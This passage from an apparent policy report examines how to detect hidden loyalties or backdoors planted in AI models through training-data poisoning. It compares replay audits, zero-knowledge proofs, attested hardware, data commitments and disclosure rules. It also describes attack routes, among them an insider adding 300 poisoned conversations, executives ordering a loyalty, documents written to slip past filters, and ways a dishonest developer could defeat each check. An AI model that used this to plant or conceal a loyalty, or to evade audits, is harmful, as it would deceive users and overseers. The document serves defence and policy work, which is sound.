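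Exactness made training take about five times as much GPU time as it would with ordinary optimised software, and the run lasted 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues therefore used only a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Their model scored 50.1 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

Nobody expects one auditor to replay the whole run, which would take a single H100 more than three and a half years at the original speed. Replaying 1.2% of it would take about 16 days and give a good chance of catching poison spread over 250 steps. If the poison were in only five steps, the auditor would need to replay 45%, which would take 600 days. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each certify some of the 80,957 steps until they have covered the whole run. This suits an open model, but a company that keeps its data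 secret would have to rely on a few trusted auditors.

Exact replay is easier for fine-tuning, which takes far fewer steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, consider a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to check the work. Their procedure resembles that of most replay systems:

1. The company records a hash of the weights, data and settings at each step, and saves regular checkpoints.
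2. When training ends, it seals the record by committing to all of it.
3. Only then does a random draw select the steps to check.
4. The company hands over the data and checkpoints for those steps, and the auditor reruns them.

The order matters because a company that knew which steps the auditor would check could behave honestly on only those steps. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every one exactly, as long as the auditor used the same type of GPU and the same software. Keeping the computation reproducible and recording it slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%.

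In one test, the researchers planted two false reports and a skipped update in a run of 100 steps. A random audit stopped when it found one of the false reports, after about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the run itself. The researchers also tried using reported figures, such as sudden changes in loss, to choose which steps to check. This made audits up to 67% faster when the fault was a wrong learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights), but 38% slower when the fault was skipped updates, which rarely stood out in those figures. They did not test adding undeclared data in a live run, and they excluded from the audit's scope any harmful data that the company had properly committed.

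Other systems accept some inexactness to reduce the computation needed. Su and colleagues measure how much honest results vary across ten kinds of GPU and reject anything beyond that range. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, added 14.3% computing overhead, and caught every attack they tried, while rejecting fewer than 0.5% of honest steps under fixed settings. They claim to catch only deviations large enough to show up in the gradients.

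Liu and Sharma's system records a small fingerprint of the weights after each update and replays about 1% of updates. It slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. In Liu and Sharma's tests, it was almost certain to catch undeclared data in the amounts that poisoning studies have found effective, unlike Choi and colleagues' method. But the tests spread the undeclared data evenly through training, which is the easiest case for random checks. To run quickly, the system also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for their intended use, academics competing on a leaderboard, but it is much less reasonable for a large AI company whose leaders want to hide something.

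| Work | What the verifier does | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Tests memorisation, retrains some segments | 1 billion (pretraining) | 1.3% of training, before any retraining |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Replays steps exactly | 1.61 billion (pretraining) | About 5 times ordinary training |
| Liu and Sharma | Compares fingerprints, replays 1% of updates | 2 billion (pretraining) | Up to 19% slower training |
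| Su and colleagues | Replays within a tolerance | 4 billion (post-training) | 14.3% more computing |
| Xia and colleagues | Replays steps exactly | 14 billion (fine-tuning) | 13% to 50% slower training at 7 billion, plus the audit |

The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and was trained on 38 times as many tokens as Gensyn's model. These experiments also covered pretraining and fine-tuning on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer could in principle commit to each batch of answers as the model generated it. To check a batch, an auditor would have to rerun the generation and scoring of the answers as well as the weight update.

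### Zero-knowledge proofs

Every replay system requires the developer to show somebody its data and weights, at least for the steps being checked. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could prove that it followed the declared procedure on the committed data while keeping the data and the model private. The verifier also wouldn't have to sample steps, because the proof can cover all of them.

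*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents such proofs for fine-tuning with small adapters. Each proof links the finished model to a public starting model, a declared training program and a commitment to the dataset. The proof takes up 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone can check it in less than a fifth of a second. Producing it is much slower, taking 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each training step. The method also has to replace some of the model's usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

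A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would therefore take about five to nine hours to prove, which a bank or hospital might accept. But if each proved step covers 2,048 tokens, the length Akgül and colleagues used, K2-Horizon's 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning would take one machine at least 86 years to prove. Many machines could share the work, but each step would probably also take longer to prove, because K2-Horizon is a very large model and its makers trained more than a small adapter.

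Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. They instead prove how well the finished model performs on text chosen by an auditor. For the operations they covered, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't cover the training, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training was, and it can't show what data the developer used.

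*ZKPROV* (2025) is a compromise that ties a model to an authorised dataset without proving each training step. It is meant for fields such as healthcare, where users want to know that a model learned from an approved source. Its stated guarantee is that the model was trained on that dataset, but anyone looking for hidden loyalties also needs assurance that it was trained on nothing else.

### Attested hardware

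Computer chips can also provide evidence of what they have run. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine can't read or secretly alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can check the signature before trusting the machine's output, a process called attestation.

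For training, the protected software could check each document against the Merkle root before using it, then sign a hash of the finished weights. An outsider would need to examine only the software and the signature. *PAL*M* (2026) notes that recent GPUs such as the H100 have made heavy computation of this kind possible inside protected environments.

The slowdown from protected hardware looks modest so far, at least for running models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Training across thousands of GPUs involves much more communication between machines, so these figures may not apply to it. Many existing computers have protected areas only in their main processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training there as often impractical. It proposes that a small protected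 core hold the model and recheck random samples of the work done by ordinary GPUs, so detecting tampering again depends on the chance that the affected work is sampled.

An attestation's signature also identifies only the program, so if that program accepts any file, the signature doesn't show which files it received. For this reason, Akgül and colleagues argue that protected hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a developer used. Attestation also assumes that the chips have no exploitable flaws, but Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI software on protected hardware still faces such risks. A developer has physical access to its machines and plenty of time to look for a flaw. A government worried about a foreign state's influence would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

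### What a commitment is still good for

A commitment preserves evidence, so it can be useful long before anyone can prove that a large model was trained on the committed data. Suppose a developer publishes the root of its dataset on the day it finishes training, somewhere it can't later edit. Two years later, investigators learn that a foreign intelligence service had infiltrated one of the developer's data suppliers, and they ask for everything the supplier provided. The developer, or an insider with access to the archive, could remove the incriminating files and hand over the rest. The commitment would let investigators detect this, because the altered dataset would no longer match the published root.

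The developer could still refuse to cooperate or say that it had lost the data, but a gap in the archive would be a reason to investigate. An honest developer also benefits because it can show that it has not tampered with the evidence.

A commitment has to be made before suspicion arises, because a later one fixes only the data the developer has at that point, which an insider may already have altered. It also has to cover the actual text. For the later stages of K2-Horizon's training, a hash of the released software would not fix the data that the software regenerates, but a root computed from the original text would let an outsider check whether the regenerated text matches.

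If the commitment also covers the order of the data, the settings and the checkpoints, investigators can replay suspicious steps years later, when they know where to look and computing may be cheaper. They would need the developer to have kept all of this material, and they would probably need the same type of GPU and software. A lead would help far more than extra computing power, because investigators who know which week of training to examine don't have to sample the run at random.

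Leaders who wanted to plant a loyalty would then have to decide, before releasing the model, whether to include the poisoned data in the commitment. If they included it, anyone who later gained access to the dataset could find it. If they left it out, they would have published a false record, and an employee's backup copy or a replay of the right training steps could reveal the omission.

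## What would a disclosure rule aimed at hidden loyalties ask for, and what would it cost?

A disclosure rule aimed at hidden loyalties would require developers to keep detailed records of their training data and show them to outside auditors in confidence. Researchers have proposed keeping most of these records, usually as good security practice rather than as a legal requirement. A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would give auditors wide access to developers' files, but its audit provisions don't specify any records about training data. For text, storing the records would cost very little compared with training a large model. The more serious drawbacks are slower work and the risk of exposing trade secrets, personal data or the developer's defences.

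### What developers would have to keep and show

The tamper-proof record of training data that Forethought recommends would amount to a complete manifest, which the developer could keep private. An auditor could compare manifests from different dates to find every item added, removed or altered.

A developer could rewrite a manifest that only it holds, so a rule could also require the developer to file a cryptographic commitment to the manifest with a regulator before releasing the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar practice within the company, which would keep signed records of every checkpoint, including its data sources and settings, and regularly re-hash stored datasets.

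Provenance records are most useful for post-training and synthetic data, where the developer can usually trace each item's author. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine purchased data especially closely. An auditor could compare the developer's entries with a third party's records, such as a supplier's delivery list. A University of Southampton policy blog goes further and argues that the UK should treat data provenance as national infrastructure.

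A log of changes would show who added or edited data, and which filters and rewriting programs the developer ran on it. If poison turned up later, investigators could use the log to find which step introduced it. Auditors could also test the filters by submitting samples that should fail, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing.

These records are much less useful if the data itself is gone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping several copies in different places, and a law would also need to specify how long to keep them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives on the oversight of advanced AI, would make developers keep audit reports for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. Lawmakers could set the same period for training data. A longer period would be safer if the model had generated training data for its successors, because those models might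 have inherited a loyalty from it.

Finally, outsiders would need access. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify developers' safety claims without deeper access. The essay *We need 3rd party training run assessments* suggests starting with tests of intermediate checkpoints and gradually working up to inspection of the data.

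The table shows how each measure would help in the three cases, and how a dishonest developer could defeat it.

| Measure | Outsider poisons public data | Insider adds data | Leaders plant a loyalty | How a dishonest developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Finds exact copies of a known poisoned document | Reveals unexplained additions | Helps only if they list the data | Leave items out |
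| Commitment | Preserves the evidence | Makes later deletion detectable | Forces them to include the data or lodge a false record | Commit to one dataset and train on another |
| Provenance records | Find other items from the same source | Reveal a false source if the supplier's records differ | Identify who ordered the data | Give the data an innocent purpose |
| Change log | Shows which filters the poison passed | Identifies the account and the approver | Identifies staff to question | Make changes outside the logged system |
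| Duty to keep data | Allows new searches after an attack comes to light | Lets investigators read the added items | Helps only if they kept the data | Delete data and call it an accident |
| Confidential access | Adds expertise | Adds a check that the insider doesn't control | Lets someone outside their control look | Restrict what auditors can see or run |

### An insider adds 300 conversations

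Suppose a developer has a fine-tuning set of 1.7 million items, about the size of OLMo 2's post-training data. The team approves it on 3 March. On 9 March an engineer adds 300 conversations meant to give the model a hidden behaviour, and labels them as part of a supplier's delivery. Training begins on 12 March. Lamerton and Roger used 60,000 conversations to build a narrow loyalty, so 300 would probably be too few for one, but might be enough for a simpler backdoor.

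The public summary would be the same with or without the 300 conversations. The manifest of 12 March would list 1,700,300 items, and nobody reading only that manifest would have a reason to pick out the new ones. An auditor who compared it with the manifest of 3 March would find them within minutes. If the engineer had overwritten existing items instead, the totals would match but 300 hashes would differ.

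A commitment's date would determine what it showed. If it were made on 3 March, it would not match the data used in training, so the auditor could tell that the data had changed. A commitment made after training would match, because it would also cover the 300 conversations. It would still be useful, since the engineer could no longer delete them without causing a mismatch.

The provenance records would attribute 40,300 items to the supplier. If the supplier's records showed that it had delivered only 40,000, the auditor would know that 300 had come from somewhere else. The change log would give the time of the addition, the account that made it and any colleague who approved it. If a spy had used the engineer's password, the log would still identify the correct file, although it would name the wrong person.

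The auditor could then read the 300 conversations in five hours, at a minute each. Reading the full dataset at that speed would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. Even if the conversations looked harmless and nobody knew what they were meant to teach, the developer could remove them because nobody had authorised them, then resume training from the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on them.

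Real datasets change far more often than this one. If 50 people each added one batch every working day for six months, the log would contain more than 6,000 additions. Software could match most of them to a purchase order or an assigned task. But if 1% had faulty paperwork, the auditor would have to investigate about 60, nearly all of them innocent.

The records would be much weaker evidence if the chief executive had ordered the 300 conversations. The conversations would be in the approved version from the start, with a plausible purpose and the right signatures. An auditor would have to recognise the problem from the text, or question the people named in the log.

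The records would also not show whether the executive had swapped in a different model after training, so Forethought combines data tracking with controls that stop anyone from replacing the deployed model. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reports a prototype that checks whether its live service's outputs come from a specific set of weights. Such a check could detect a swap after approval, but someone would still have to establish how those weights were produced.

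### What the 2026 bills and standards contain

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving auditors the access they would need. It was introduced on 23 July 2026, after critics said its sponsors wanted to override too much state law (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). The bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks, and to give the auditor access to all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the job.

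The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their safety measures were adequate and to report at least every six months.

Three parts of the bill fit hidden loyalties poorly:

- A developer's safety framework must explain how it protects model weights from unauthorised changes, but the bill's list of required contents does not mention training data.
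- The incidents that developers must report include unauthorised modification of the weights. Training on data that a chief executive had ordered would arguably count as authorised.
- The bill defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A model that slanted its advice for years might never cause such an incident.

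Lawmakers could fix much of this by adding training data to the security requirements, listing the records that developers must keep, and making any undisclosed loyalty reportable, whoever authorised it.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that the law require developers to have a security programme that covers the entire development environment and protects against insiders. Developers would describe the programme publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. The framework also proposes anonymous reporting channels and whistleblower protection, but not a manifest. If staff learned of an order to plant a loyalty, these channels and protections could matter as much as the records.

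Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary standards, written by NIST, that would include data provenance tracking, controls on who can change data, and monitoring for insider threats. They propose three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million to spend, and the highest against state operations with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. They think the two higher levels need more research before companies can adopt them. Government agencies could meanwhile use the standards when choosing AI systems to buy.

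Some states are also moving towards outside audits. ML Strategies, a consultancy, reports that Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of advanced models. A separate bill in Congress, *H.R. 8094* (2026), would instead direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms.

### What the records would cost

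Storing text is cheap. At about four bytes per token, K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would take up roughly 60 terabytes. Three copies would cost about $43,000 a year at $20 per terabyte per month. Images and video would take far more space, and developers would also have to save the text that models generate during reinforcement learning.

A full record of training is much more expensive than a record of the data. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the weights and other information at every training step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. The table shows why for a model with 375 billion parameters, assuming two bytes per parameter and 500,000 training steps.

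| What the developer keeps | Storage | Cost per year at $20 per terabyte per month |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the pretraining text | 180 terabytes | $43,000 |
| Weights at every thousandth step | 375 terabytes | $90,000 |
| Weights at every step | 375,000 terabytes | $90 million |

A rule could reasonably require regular checkpoints but not a copy of the weights at every step.

Audits would cost more than storage, mostly because skilled people would have to investigate what the software found. The controls would also slow down the developer's own staff. If 200 researchers each lost 15 minutes a day waiting for approvals, the company would lose the work of about six full-time people. Banerjee and Aarne say many of their measures reduce productivity in this way, which discourages companies from adopting them, and they call for research into versions that are easier to use.

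Developers' strongest objection to publication is probably that it would expose trade secrets. A public manifest would give competitors the complete list of sources that xAI is fighting in court to protect, and provenance records would also reveal its suppliers and its methods for generating data. Confidential access would greatly reduce this risk, though an auditor who later joined a competitor could still bring some of that knowledge with them.

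Keeping personal data as evidence conflicts with respecting privacy. Fine-tuning sets may include users' conversations, and European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. A developer could delete a conversation but keep its hash, so that the rest of the dataset could still be checked against the commitment. Auditors could no longer read the deleted conversation, but they could compare the number of deletions with the number of erasure requests, which would make it harder for a developer to disguise the removal of poisoned data as a privacy measure.

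Copyright gives developers another reason not to keep complete records. A manifest of every book and article used in training would be valuable evidence for authors suing over that use, and a court might order the developer to release it even if the auditor had signed a confidentiality agreement. Lawmakers could restrict the use of audit records in other lawsuits, but that would also deny authors evidence of real infringement. Without such a restriction, developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for short retention periods and vague entries.

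### Would publication help attackers?

Publishing details of the training data would help attackers, but how much depends on which details are published. Anyone planning an attack can already assume that most large models are trained on Common Crawl and public code, so naming those sources reveals little. Names of small suppliers would be more useful to an intelligence service looking for a company to infiltrate. A list of websites used for the last model would also suggest which ones the developer might collect again.

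Details of the filters are the most sensitive. Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to show that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to get about 250,000 into the collected data for 250 to survive. They estimate that even 250,000 documents would make up only about 0.0003% of the tokens used to train a very large future model. An attacker who understood the filter could write documents to avoid it and would then need far fewer. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep filters secret, even from most of their own staff, by giving different teams responsibility for different stages.

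Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that keeping the filters secret by dividing up the work could make them worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system. Those people would be well placed to plant data themselves, so an auditor would have to see the filters even if almost nobody else did.

Forethought proposes experiments that could show how much it matters to keep defences secret. One team tries to poison a model while another tries to detect the poisoning. In the first round the attackers can't practise against the defences, and in the second they can. If practice gives the attackers a large advantage, companies should restrict details of both their filters and their audits.

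On the other hand, publishing the data lets it be examined by people who would never get confidential access. Thiel's team found abuse images in LAION-5B without needing LAION's permission. A small developer with an open dataset may get more scrutiny from volunteers than it could afford to pay for. But a commercial developer's post-training data would be much harder to publish than LAION-5B's links to public images.

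### Showing the records in confidence

The main reply to most of these objections is confidential access. Auditors would see the manifest, the logs and the data, while the public could receive the commitment and the auditor's opinion on whether the records were complete. The FRONTIER Act is similar in that developers would publish a summary of each annual audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

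Such access has to be practical as well as legal. For the annual audit, the FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the developer's premises. A manifest of ten billion items is too long to check by reading, so auditors would need to run their own software on the developer's machines. A dishonest developer could load a cleaned copy of the data onto those machines, but an auditor could detect the substitution if the developer had already lodged a commitment to the original data.

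Auditors also need to be independent of the companies that hire them. The bill would stop developers from tying an auditor's payment to the result and would bar auditors who have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic warns that companies might choose the least demanding evaluators, and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random. Evaluators would become targets for spies, so the same framework would require those with privileged access to protect that access.

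A disclosure rule would also be hard to get started. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* points out that developers have little reason to reveal such sensitive intellectual property until assessors have reliable methods. Assessors can't easily develop those methods without seeing how the leading companies do post-training. Gradual access would help, but an assessor who had checkpoints without data could not make any of the comparisons in the insider example.

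### Is the effort better spent elsewhere?

Many of the researchers most worried about secret loyalties don't put disclosure first. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle openly stated loyalties, but that secret ones are designed to evade such oversight and need technical solutions. Its companion, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, asks developers to treat the training pipeline as a security problem, test models for loyalty to particular principals, and stop assuming that people with access, including executives, can be trusted. It asks governments to buy AI from several companies and get evaluation tools from independent sources. None of these recommendations requires developers to disclose their training data.

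Anthropic's experience is weak evidence that reviewing training data for poisoning has a low yield. In May 2026 Anthropic planned a systematic check of its training data against the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. By October it had checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped doing the check routinely. The evidence is weak because the check was not designed to find secret loyalties, and the data may not have contained anything planted.

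A stronger argument for putting security and model audits first is that complete data tracking may not be ready in time. Forethought thinks data poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. If that happens within a few years, it expects that many companies will not yet have complete data tracking. It would therefore give about 55% of additional research effort to defences that work without such tracking and 40% to defences that use it. But it regards defences that work without tracking as only a temporary measure.

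A company largely doesn't have to choose between security and disclosure, because to catch a rogue engineer it needs the same manifests and change logs that an outside auditor would ask for. Anthropic plans to have centralised records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of manipulation by insiders. Outside access to records like these would add relatively little to the cost of keeping them. It would help most when the people in charge of the controls are planting the loyalty, which is the case internal security handles worst.

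Legislation is likely to move more slowly than the technology. The FRONTIER Act's first annual audits would be due no sooner than a year after it became law, whereas Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027. Companies therefore have reason to start keeping the records before lawmakers decide who may see them.
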